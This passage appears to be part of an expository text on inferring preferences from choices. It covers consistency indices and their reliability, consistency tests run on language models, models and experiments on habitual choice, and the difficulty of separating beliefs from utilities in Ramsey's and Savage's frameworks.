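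None of the indices has a natural cutoff. Echenique recalls that Varian suggested 0.95 for the CCEI for "sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to that number. Scores also depend on the budgets, so random choosers' scores are a useful benchmark too. Echenique recommends reporting several indices side by side.

### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange. One of the two accounts, chosen at random with equal chances, then paid out. The average CCEI was 0.881. People with high incomes scored about 3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, and the young scored about 5 percentage points higher than the old.

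The study also found that, among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with 15–19% more wealth. Adding further controls, such as past income, barely changed the estimate. This is still a correlation, and something the researchers didn't measure, such as carefulness, might raise both the score and wealth.

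A high score in this experiment did not always mean good decisions. Twenty-nine participants put almost all their points into the same account every time. This was perfectly consistent, but it often meant choosing the account that gave fewer points when both were equally likely to pay. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice to the data with the two accounts swapped. Someone who cares only about the money should be indifferent to the swap. With these copies included, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

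People may behave differently when they shop for themselves than in an experiment. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two for 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, totalled by month, and gave the same customers 22 choices like those in the Dutch study. The average CCEI was almost the same, at 0.946 for the shopping and 0.941 for the experiment.

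Although the averages are similar, 77% of people in the experiment scored clearly better than chance, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. To estimate what each person would have scored by chance, Chen and colleagues took the shares of the budget that the person had spent on each good and shuffled them across the different budgets. A score of 0.946 is weaker evidence of consistency when shuffling the same shopper's purchases often gives a similar score.

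The way researchers add up purchases matters even more. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) tracks the purchases of 1,664 Danish households by day and barcode. It estimates that poor decisions cost households about half of their day-to-day budgets, whereas studies of monthly totals suggest a few per cent. Crawford and Pless prefer the detailed data because totals require assumptions about which products belong together. But daily data can make sensible behaviour look erratic, for example when a household buys three weeks' worth of coffee in one trip.

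They reply that scores that merely reflected the daily data would not be related to people's feelings, yet households that reported more stress and worry made more consistent choices. This is good evidence that the scores contain some information about the households, but it doesn't show that the households wasted half their money.

### Is consistency a stable trait?

If consistency were a general ability, people who scored well in one setting should score well in another. Chen and colleagues found essentially no correlation between customers' scores in the experiment and in the supermarket on any of the four indices. In a second experiment with 302 people, the correlations between scores for choices about risk, sharing money and food ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, correlations between scores for different foods or different years were below 0.2.

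Scores are unsteady even when people repeat the same test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, analysed eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. They estimated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the usual standards, below 0.5 is poor and above 0.75 is good. When they compared two halves of the Dutch choices, reliability was 0.50 for the CCEI and 0.16 for the Houtman-Maks index. When they retested 97 people after five months, using 80 choices each time, reliability was just over 0.5 for both measures.

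Careless mistakes don't seem to explain this, because neither consistency nor reliability improved when Nitsch and colleagues let participants revise some of their earlier choices. They suggest instead that most people are about equally consistent, which leaves little difference between people for the test to detect. In their data, predicting that a person would score the population average next time was about twice as accurate as predicting that they would repeat their previous score.

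Other evidence suggests that the choice of index matters. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the correlation between scores in two rounds of the same task was about zero for the CCEI and the money pump, but 0.30 for the Houtman-Maks index and 0.35 for the minimum cost index. The last two may be less sensitive to a single extreme choice.

So an observer should treat a consistency score mainly as a description of one record. This is compatible with the link between scores and wealth in the Netherlands, because an unreliable measure can still reveal an average tendency across hundreds of households. But an observer should not conclude from one person's low score that she is a poor decision-maker, or assume that someone who shops consistently is also consistent in choosing how to get to work.

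### Tests on language models

Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Yiting Chen and colleagues gave similar tests to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The model divided budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so they could not reveal every kind of inconsistency.

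A later study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), separates consistency about the content of the options from sensitivity to how they are presented. Twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. They almost never chose an investment that was worse in both respects, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to a different position in the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

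These effects changed the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they reversed a choice only when two options were nearly tied. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, and might do better if they could reason first. A test that always presents the options in the same format would miss this sensitivity, in people as well as in models. Detecting it requires offering the same options again with only the order or the labels changed.

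### What to do when a record fails

Choi and colleagues write that someone might violate GARP because she miscalculates, clicks on the wrong option, uses a simple rule to save effort, or has preferences that depend on something the observer hasn't recorded. Habit could also cause violations. The observer has four main ways to respond, and the best one depends on which cause is most likely.

The first is to treat the deviations as noise. In a random utility model, the person chooses the option with the highest total of its utility and a random disturbance. With a common assumption about the disturbances, the probability of choosing A over B is

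1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ)),

where τ is the size of the noise. If cycling is worth 8 to Nora, the bus is worth 6 and τ is 1, she will cycle 88% of the time. If the difference were only 0.2, she would cycle 55% of the time. This approach uses every choice and makes a prediction that the observer can check, which is that reversals should be common between nearly equal options and rare otherwise. It works badly if the deviations are large or always go in the same direction. With enough noise, the model can also accommodate almost any record while predicting very little.

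A simpler version for purchases ignores any revealed preference that disappears when each budget is multiplied by the CCEI. The remaining comparisons fit a utility function, as the function for Ravi showed. Polisson and Quah mention Dziewulski's psychological justification for this, which is that people can't reliably tell similar bundles apart.

The second option is to drop the choices that cause the inconsistency. This makes sense if the observer has an independent reason to distrust them, such as a price that looks like a typing error. Early choices in an unfamiliar task may also deserve less weight. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. Without such a reason, it matters how many choices the observer has to drop. If the observer drops one of Alice's ten choices, the rest clearly show her usual tastes. But if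 the observer drops five of Bob's choices, or one of Ravi's two, the rest can show either of two opposite tastes, depending on which ones are dropped.

The third option is to split the record by context and fit a separate ranking to each part. This is the natural choice if the person's preferences really vary with the season, the time of day or who she is with. But even a meaningless split can never lower the record's scores, because each part contains fewer chances for a contradiction.

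Chen and colleagues compared real splits with random ones. When they combined a customer's spring and autumn purchases, the CCEI fell on average 0.012 below the lower of the two separate scores. When they divided the same purchases at random, it fell by 0.009. The difference was small but statistically significant, and customers leaned more towards vegetables in spring. Splitting by meal times and by discounts also gave small but significant differences, while splitting by working days did not. A good split should therefore have a plausible reason behind it, ideally one the observer thought of before looking at the choices, and should remove more contradictions than a random split.

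The fourth option is to give up on a single ranking. This is reasonable when a person's contradictions are large, keep recurring, and remain after any sensible split. Echenique outlines a way to measure how far such a person is from having one ranking, by fitting a separate utility function to each choice and seeing how similar the functions can be made.

An observer who gives up on a single ranking can still use the comparisons that don't depend on the contradiction. Suppose that Nora, whose choices among the bus, the car and the bicycle form a circle, also chose each of them over walking. Walking comes last whichever choice in the circle the observer discards. Her record is evidence against a plan to walk to work every day, but it doesn't show whether she should take the bus every day instead.

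## Telling habitual choices from deliberate ones

Perfectly regular behaviour may reveal little about what a person wants now. Suppose Nora has taken the bus to work every day for two years when a tram line opens with a stop near her door. The next morning she takes the bus again. She may have compared the two and preferred the bus, or she may have walked to the bus stop as usual without thinking about the tram. The record of her choices is the same either way, and it passes the consistency tests, as any record of a single repeated choice does.

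If Nora didn't think about the tram, her bus ride was a habituated response, meaning an action that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh comparison of the options. Such a response repeats an earlier choice even after the options have changed. An observer who treats the ride as an ordinary choice will conclude that Nora prefers the bus to the tram, even though she has never compared them.

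### Two meanings of "habit"

Economists also use the word "habit" when tastes depend on past consumption, which is usually called habit formation. Someone who smoked heavily last month may want cigarettes more this month but still think carefully about every packet she buys. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) quotes Samuelson's 1952 remark that the wine someone drank yesterday can affect how she chooses between wine and milk today.

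People may repeat a choice automatically or through habit formation, where past consumption changes their tastes. If Nora takes the bus automatically, the ride is poor evidence of what she prefers today. But if she buys cigarettes because smoking has changed her tastes, the purchase does show what she prefers today, as long as the observer's description of the options includes how much she has been smoking.

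### Cerigioni's model of automatic choice

Cerigioni (2019), in *Dual decision processes*, models a person who sometimes repeats old choices and sometimes compares the options. Each time she has to choose, she goes through these steps:

1. She compares the current situation with every earlier one. Each pair of situations has a similarity between 0 and 1.
2. If the similarity to some earlier situation is above her personal threshold, and what she chose then is available again, she chooses it again.
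3. Otherwise, she compares the options and picks the one she likes best.

The threshold reflects how much effort it takes her to think. When thinking takes more effort, the threshold is lower and she repeats past choices more often. If she could repeat several different choices, the model doesn't specify which one she picks.

Suppose Nora eats lunch at a canteen with a changing menu. One similarity measure Cerigioni suggests is the number of features two situations share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For menus, the features are the dishes. The first two menus below have five different dishes between them and share four, so their similarity is 0.8.

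| Day | Menu | Choice | Most similar earlier day she could have copied | Most similar earlier day with the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pasta, soup, salad, pie | pasta | none | none |
| 2 | curry, pasta, soup, salad, pie | pasta | day 1 (0.8) | day 1 (0.8) |
| 3 | curry, pasta, soup, fish | curry | day 2 (0.5) | none |
| 4 | curry, pasta, omelette | curry | day 3 (0.4) | day 3 (0.4) |
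| 5 | curry, pasta, soup, fish, dumplings | curry | day 3 (0.8) | day 3 (0.8) |

An observer can see the menus and the choices, but not Nora's tastes or her threshold. Her choices seem inconsistent, because she chose pasta over curry on day 2 and curry over pasta on day 3. Cerigioni's algorithm identifies which choices were deliberate.

It starts with dishes that Nora had never chosen before, since she couldn't have been repeating herself. The pasta on day 1 and the curry on day 3 were therefore deliberate choices. Her threshold must also be at least 0.5, because on day 3 she didn't repeat the pasta from day 2, which had a similarity of 0.5.

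The algorithm then looks for other choices that she couldn't have copied. On day 4 she chose curry again, but the only earlier day with curry had a similarity of 0.4. That is below her threshold, so this choice was deliberate too. In a longer record, each deliberate choice can raise the lower limit on the threshold and so reveal more deliberate choices.

The algorithm uses contradictions to find automatic choices. Deliberate choices all come from one ranking, so they can't contradict each other, and at least one choice in any contradiction must be automatic. If only one is automatic, it must be the one made in the more familiar situation. Of days 2 and 3, day 2 was the more familiar, so Nora must have copied that day's pasta from day 1, which means her threshold is below 0.8. Day 5 was just as similar to an earlier day, so that choice was automatic too.

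The deliberate choices show that Nora prefers pasta to soup, salad and pie, and curry to pasta, soup, fish and omelette. They show nothing about dumplings. An observer who removed the inconsistency by dropping only the choice of pasta on day 2 would have kept the automatic choice on day 5 and ranked curry above dumplings.

### What the algorithm assumes

The observer has to know how similar the situations seem to Nora. Cerigioni argues that people in the same society largely agree about similarity, for instance that an Italian restaurant is more like a French one than a Chinese one, and differ mainly in their thresholds. A rough ordering is often enough, such as knowing only that a small change in one price makes less difference than a large change in every price. Even without information about similarity, the observer can treat first-time choices as deliberate and any choice that contradicts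 them as automatic.

The algorithm will usually leave more choices unclassified if the ordering is rough or missing. Cerigioni also outlines a way to estimate similarity from a large population, by checking how many more people stick with an old choice than their tastes would predict. This requires knowing how tastes vary across the population.

A second assumption is that deliberate choices are perfectly consistent. The algorithm therefore attributes every contradiction to habit, although Nora might have misread the menu or stopped liking pasta overnight. Two first-time choices that contradict each other would still refute the model, whatever measure of similarity it uses.

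The algorithm counts the first recorded choice as deliberate because there is nothing earlier to copy, but an observer rarely sees the start of someone's history. If Nora had been eating pasta at the canteen for years before day 1, her first recorded lunch could be as automatic as the second.

The model also explains how a habit can continue after the reasons for it are gone. Suppose the bus ride gets a minute longer every month. Each month is much like the last, so Nora keeps taking the bus. After two years the ride is 24 minutes longer, and she would no longer choose it if she thought about it. A sudden change is more likely to make her compare her options again.

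The direction of the change matters too. If prices rise so much that a shopper can't afford her usual basket, she has to reconsider what to buy. If prices fall, she can keep buying the same basket without noticing that she could now afford something better. A choice made just after a price rise may therefore be better evidence of her tastes than one made just after a price cut.

### Making the reward worthless

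Psychologists can test for automatic behaviour more directly, by changing what an action leads to. Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test, outcome devaluation, for rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. The rat then gets another chance to press the lever, which no longer delivers food so that the rat can't learn anything new during the test.

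A rat that presses the lever to get pellets should now press less. If it presses as much as before, the lever and its surroundings are probably triggering the action. In early experiments, rats pressed less after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training.

More training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed less, as a group, if they had just drunk some. But when the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive to devaluation soon after their first session. A clear cue may matter as much as the number of repetitions.

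The effect of extensive training has been even harder to reproduce in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training strengthens habits, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, and failed every time.

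In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised only twice with each warning signal, while others practised 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Those who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

Two other teams also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day, so the teams argued that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth real money. After training, they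 announced that one of the two would now cost the students money.

Again, longer training didn't produce stronger habits. Seventy-one students clearly cut back on the key presses that would now lose them money, and most of the other 36 cut back a little. The students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued prize as less unpleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the other two teams' data. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that a record of persistent behaviour isn't enough to show a habit. If Nora keeps going to an exercise class after she has lost interest in fitness, she may be going out of habit or to see her friends.

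A different test gave the same result. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward valuable but made the action counterproductive. At first, people earned coins 60% of the time when they pressed a key and never when they waited. Later, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but waiting earned them 90%. In the first experiment, people cut back on pressing a key they had practised for 24 two-minute blocks just as much as one they had practised for six. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra training.

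Habits are easier to detect when people have to act quickly. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised responding to a set of signals, then learned that some of the correct responses had changed. When they had little time to prepare, they often gave the old responses, especially after longer training. With more time, they could avoid this. Several teams have repeated the finding that such errors are common only under time pressure.

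*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern. Extra practice biased people towards the practised behaviour when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the effect had mostly disappeared by two and a half to three seconds. Rafei and colleagues caution that switching to a new response isn't the same as noticing that a reward has lost its value, so the two kinds of test may measure different things.

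The failures show that repetition alone is poor evidence of a habitual response. When people have time to think and know that an action has become pointless, they usually stop. The failures don't show that everyday habits are weak, because Nora's two years of bus rides gave her far more practice than any of these experiments provided.

### Crawford's test of habit formation

Habit formation requires a different test because the person is still comparing her options. Crawford considers a consumer whose satisfaction each quarter depends on what she buys then and on how much tobacco she bought the quarter before. She knows future prices, plans her spending over her whole life, and gives less weight to later satisfaction.

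When this consumer buys tobacco, she takes two effects into account:

price today = value of smoking now + value today of its effect on next quarter

The second value is negative if smoking now will make her worse off later. Suppose a packet costs £5 and smoking it will reduce her satisfaction next quarter by the equivalent of £2. She will buy it only if smoking it now is worth at least £7 to her. An observer who ignores next quarter would conclude that the last packet she bought was worth only £5 to her at the time.

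The observer sees the price but not how it divides into the two values. Crawford therefore treats last quarter's tobacco as an extra item in this quarter's bundle, with its own unobserved price, which may be negative. The test looks for a discount rate and a way of splitting the tobacco prices that make all the purchases consistent. Purchases are consistent here if, for every sequence of bundles that ends where it began, the total cost of swapping each bundle for the next, using the prices of the bundle being replaced, is not negative. For each of many discount rates, a computer uses linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, to check whether such a split exists.

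Crawford applied the test separately to each of 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using quarterly data from 1985 to 1997. Each household appeared in the survey for up to eight quarters. The table compares the households' pass rates with those of consumers who choose at random. The last column shows the difference between the two rates, a measure Crawford takes from the economist Reinhard Selten.

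| Model | Households that pass | Random choosers that pass | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP only | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Lifetime planning without habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits for all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Allowing tobacco to affect tastes for one quarter raises the pass rate fivefold, but raises it just as much for random choosers. The two-quarter version does best, although about 80% of random choosers would also pass. This is some evidence that past smoking affects tastes, but much weaker evidence than the 91% pass rate suggests.

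Crawford also notes that quarterly totals smooth out purchases, which can look like habit formation. The test can't rule out automatic repetition either, because a household that bought exactly the same things every quarter would pass it, as it would pass GARP.

### From products to ingredients

Someone who craves sugar can satisfy the craving with several brands of cereal. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, therefore extends Crawford's test from products to their characteristics, such as sugar and salt. The extended test requires that the price of each product a household bought can be explained as the total value of the product's characteristics, including their effects on future tastes. It also requires the household's choices to be consistent, given those values.

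Auer tested the cereal purchases of 2,282 American households. When the model allowed sugar and sodium to be habit-forming, 54.69% passed, compared with 52.37% when it allowed no habits, a difference of 53 households. The model without habits is a special case of the model with them, so allowing for habits could not reduce the number that passed. Most failures came from the requirement on prices, which is the same in both models.

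The results don't show which ingredient was responsible either. Allowing habits for only sugar, only sodium or all 23 characteristics changed the result for at most two households. Auer doesn't claim to have found large sugar or salt habits, and warns that people may store cereal, so what they buy may not match what they eat.

The extension may be more useful for predicting what happens after a change. In one of Auer's calculations, eating sugar today makes a person want more tomorrow. A temporary tax cuts her consumption from 2 units to 1.8 while it lasts, and from 3 units to 2.9 in the period after it ends. A model with fixed tastes would miss the second reduction. For the same reason, an observer shouldn't assume that Nora would enjoy coffee as much after a month without it as she does now.

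### Signs of a habitual choice

In Cerigioni's model, a choice is more likely to be automatic if Nora kept making it after a better or cheaper alternative appeared, especially if everything else looked the same. Other signs are that she ignores a series of small changes but reacts suddenly to a large one, or that her choices in familiar places contradict the ones she makes in unfamiliar places.

The experiments suggest looking at how quickly Nora chose and whether she still wants the result. If she sets off for a friend's house in a hurry and finds herself walking to the bus stop for work, habit is a good explanation. If she has plenty of time and goes there every Saturday, she probably has a reason.

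People are more likely to choose deliberately when they try something for the first time, when their usual option is unavailable, or when they have just moved house or changed jobs. A few of these choices may reveal more about their preferences than months of routine.

### How much weight to give it

One way to weight habitual choices is to count a run of automatic repetitions as a single choice, made from the options available when the run began. Suppose an observer initially thinks Nora is equally likely to prefer the bus or the bicycle. When she compares them, she has an 80% chance of picking the one she prefers. She takes the bus on three similar mornings.

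If she compared the options separately on each of the three mornings, the probability that she prefers the bus rises to 98%. If she compared them only on the first morning and then repeated her choice, it rises only to 80%. The observer may not know which happened. If there is a 50% chance on each of the last two mornings that she was repeating her earlier choice, the probability that she prefers the bus is 90%. The observer can try several values for the chance of repetition, and should be cautious about any conclusion that depends heavily on it.

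An observer who ignored the repetitions completely might lose useful evidence, because a habit may come from an earlier sound judgement. As Cerigioni (2016) notes in an earlier version of *Dual decision processes*, people often stick to routines that they have consciously thought about only once. Nora's automatic choice of pasta on day 2 came from a deliberate choice on day 1, so it still reflects her preference for pasta over soup, salad and pie, but not a comparison with curry, which wasn't on the menu on day 1.

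How much we can learn about someone's preferences from a habit therefore depends on how the habit began. If Nora started taking the bus after trying both the bus and her bicycle for a month, her habit is good evidence of which she prefers. If she started because her bicycle had a flat tyre, and never went back to cycling, she may not have compared the two.

A lasting habit can also be evidence that the person still finds it acceptable. In the experiments, most people stopped doing something once it clearly cost them money and they had time to think. If Nora's bus had become unbearable, she would probably have noticed and gone back to cycling. Her two years of bus rides are therefore reasonable evidence that the bus still suits her well enough, but very weak evidence that she would prefer it to the tram.

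## Inferring beliefs together with preferences

Even a deliberate choice can mislead an observer who is wrong about what the person believed, as when Sam ate wasabi thinking it was avocado cream. An observer therefore has to infer beliefs and preferences together.

### One record, two readings

Suppose another commuter, Leo, chooses each morning between cycling and taking the bus. A dry ride is worth 1 to him and a wet ride 0, and the bus is worth the same in any weather. He cycles when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and takes the bus when it gives 50%.

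To build a preference-belief model, the observer first has to decide what probability of rain Leo had in mind each time. The observer then calculates what cycling was worth to him at that probability, and finds the values of the bus that make both of his choices the best available.

If Leo trusts the forecast, cycling was worth 0.7 when he cycled and 0.5 when he took the bus, so the bus must be worth between 0.5 and 0.7. If he instead thinks rain is half as likely as forecast, he put the chance of rain at 15% and 25%. Cycling was then worth 0.85 and 0.75, so the bus must be worth between 0.75 and 0.85. Both models reproduce his choices perfectly, but their ranges for the bus don't overlap.

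Watching more mornings of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose the observer watched Leo for years and found that he switches to the bus when the forecast reaches exactly 40%. The bus is then worth 0.6 to him if he trusts the forecast and 0.8 if he halves it. In general, if Leo multiplies every forecast by some fraction k, the bus is worth 1 − 0.4k, and the observer can't determine k from any of his choices between the bus and the bicycle.

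The two models do make different predictions about what would happen if Leo's beliefs changed. Suppose he starts to trust the forecasts after seeing figures that show they are accurate. If he trusted them already, he will carry on as before. If he had been halving them, cycling at a 30% forecast is now worth only 0.7 to him, less than taking the bus, so he will stop cycling on those mornings. The models can also differ on whether a new routine would suit him.

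### Ramsey's bets

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure beliefs and preferences together in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he first looks for an event that the person considers as likely as not, then uses it to measure their preferences, and then uses those preferences to measure their other beliefs.

The event has to be ethically neutral, which means that the person doesn't care in itself whether it happens. The toss of a coin is a good example. Suppose an observer offers Leo two bets. One gives him a dry ride if the coin lands heads and a wet ride if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. If he is indifferent between them, and p is the probability he gives to heads, then

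p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1,

so p must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the same derivation for any two prizes that the person values differently.

The observer can now use the coin to measure Leo's utilities. A coin toss between a dry ride and a wet one is worth 0.5, so if Leo would rather take the bus, the bus is worth more than 0.5. The observer can then compare the bus with a bet worth 0.75, such as one that gives Leo a dry ride unless two coins both land heads. Each further comparison halves the range of possible values.

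Once the observer knows the utilities, Leo's choices reveal how likely he thinks other events are. If he is indifferent between a sure thing and a bet with two possible prizes, the probability he gives to winning the better prize is

(utility of the sure thing − utility of the worse prize) / (utility of the better prize − utility of the worse prize).

Suppose Leo is indifferent between the bus and the bicycle when the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain. If bets with coins show that the bus is worth 0.6 to him, he thinks there is a 60% chance of a dry ride, so he trusts the forecast. If they show that it is worth 0.8, he thinks there is an 80% chance of a dry ride, so he halves the forecast chance of rain. The observer could distinguish the two models with a single bet, by offering Leo a choice between the bus and a bicycle ride that is wet only if two coins both land heads. That ride is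 worth 0.75, so he would choose the ride in the first case and the bus in the second. The bet would be awkward to stage because somebody might have to make his ride wet, so the observer might have to ask him to imagine it.

Rain itself would be a bad choice for the neutral event. If Leo feels gloomy whenever it rains, a prize he wins on a rainy day may be worth less to him than the same prize on a dry one. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott develops a version of Ramsey's theory that doesn't need neutral events.

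### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave general conditions under which a person's choices fit a set of probabilities and a utility function. He treated each option as an "act", which assigns a result to every possible state of the world. For Leo, cycling is the act that gives a dry ride if it stays dry and a wet ride if it rains.

Savage's main axioms are:

- The person can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
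- If two acts give the same result in some states, what that result is makes no difference to her choice between them.
- If she prefers one prize to another, she still does when she would receive them only if a particular event happened, as long as she thinks the event is possible.
- If she would rather bet on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so small that changing the result in any one of them wouldn't reverse her preference.

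The second axiom formalizes what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman considering whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

The fourth axiom allows an observer to compare probabilities. If Leo would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than £10 if his bus is late, he presumably thinks rain is more likely. The axiom ensures he would make the same choice for £100.

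*Savage's subjective expected utility model* states a theorem for choices with finitely many possible prizes. A person who isn't indifferent between all the prizes satisfies the axioms exactly when there are probabilities and a utility function such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so is the utility function once the observer chooses its zero and unit. With infinitely many prizes, the theorem needs one more axiom.

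The theorem requires far more data than any real record contains. The last axiom can hold only if there are infinitely many states, and the person has to rank every act anyone could describe, including impossible ones such as a dry ride through the rain. Even a person who satisfied every axiom might not think in terms of these probabilities and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that her preferences could be quite disconnected from her actual beliefs and desires.

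### Why probability and utility are hard to separate

The uniqueness of Savage's probabilities also depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, which no choice can test. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains why the axioms don't guarantee this. They rule out preferring an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains and sunglasses to an umbrella when it's dry. But they allow every prize to be worth twice as much in the rain, because this changes neither the ranking of the prizes nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

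Choices depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of the prize in that state. Suppose Nora can buy either a ticket that gets her an ice cream if tomorrow is hot or one that gets her soup if it is cold.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hot day | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of ice cream on a hot day | 10 | 20 |
| Utility of soup on a cold day | 6 | 4 |
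| Value of the ice cream ticket | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Value of the soup ticket | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |

The second model halves the probability of a hot day and doubles the utility of every prize on a hot day. It also raises the probability of a cold day by half and cuts the utility of every prize on a cold day by a third. The two models therefore agree about every choice Nora could make between bets on the weather. The same method works for any other probabilities. If p is the probability of a state in one model and u is the utility of a prize there, a second model can use any positive probability q and a utility of (p/q) × u, because

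p × u = q × (p/q) × u.

So even an unlimited record that satisfies all of Savage's axioms fits every set of beliefs that treats the same states as possible.

Economists call utility that varies in this way state-dependent. Someone who buys very little insurance against a serious illness may think she is unlikely to fall ill, or she may expect to have little use for money if she does.

The problem remains when the prizes are described in money, because the probability an observer infers can depend on the currency. Baccelli mentions an example by Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a pound will be worth $2 if the government wins an election and $1 if it loses. A trader is indifferent between winning £100 if the government wins and winning £100 if it loses. An observer who assumes a pound is always worth the same to the trader infers that the trader gives the government a 1/2 chance of winning.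 In dollars, the same bets pay $200 if the government wins and $100 if it loses. An observer who assumes a dollar is always worth the same to the trader infers a chance of 1/3, because 1/3 × 200 = 2/3 × 100.

Ramsey's method has the same difficulty. Leo's indifference between the two coin bets implies a probability of 1/2 for heads only if a dry ride is worth the same to him after heads as after tails. Baccelli objects that calling the coin ethically neutral simply assumes this. The assumption is easy to accept for a coin but much less obvious for illness, war or the death of a relative, where people's beliefs may matter most.

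### Mixing beliefs and values

In an online essay, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses Vladimir Nesov's related observation that if a probability function and a utility function can represent someone's preferences, then so can two probability functions. One can also mix these two probability functions so that it's no longer clear which represents beliefs and which represents values.

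For example, suppose Nora is waiting to hear whether her office will move to the north, east or south of the city. An observer thinks she gives these moves probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and utilities of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Dividing these by their total, 2, gives a second probability function of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For any piece of news about the move, such as "it won't be south", the ratio of the second probability to the first is proportional to Nora's expected utility after hearing it. The two probability functions are therefore enough to rank every piece of news.

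The observer can now average the two functions and treat the result as Nora's beliefs. Dividing the second function by these new beliefs gives new utilities, which the table shows multiplied by 6 to make them whole numbers.

| Office | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 | 4 |
| East | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 6 |
| South | 1/4 | 4 | 3/8 | 8 |

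Both models rank every piece of news in the same order. For example, in both, Nora would rather hear "it won't be north" than "east", and she likes hearing "east" exactly as much as "it won't be east". But in the new model she thinks a move south is more likely than she does in the original, and she prefers south to east by no more than she prefers east to north.

One commenter on the essay argues that the choice between such models is only a matter of interpretation, since it doesn't affect what anyone does. Wei Dai answers that it matters to anyone who plans to correct people's beliefs while respecting their values. His example is a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that would act on what humans would want if their beliefs were accurate. If preferences can be divided into beliefs and values in several ways, correcting the beliefs could lead to different results depending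 on the division.

Another comment offers a possible reason why people separate beliefs from preferences the way they do. If people start with similar beliefs and differ mainly in what they want, they can share information easily. Someone who trusts Nora can adopt her estimate of the chance of rain without asking for all her evidence. This may explain why the usual division is convenient, but an observer still can't infer it from choices alone.

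### What makes the split unique

The simplest solution is to assume that each prize is worth the same in every state. This assumption is often reasonable for small sums of money and events that have little effect on the person's life. The observer can make it more plausible by describing the prizes in more detail, such as by treating a wet ride and a dry ride as different prizes. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that choices may fit many probabilities and give an economic argument for selecting one of them.

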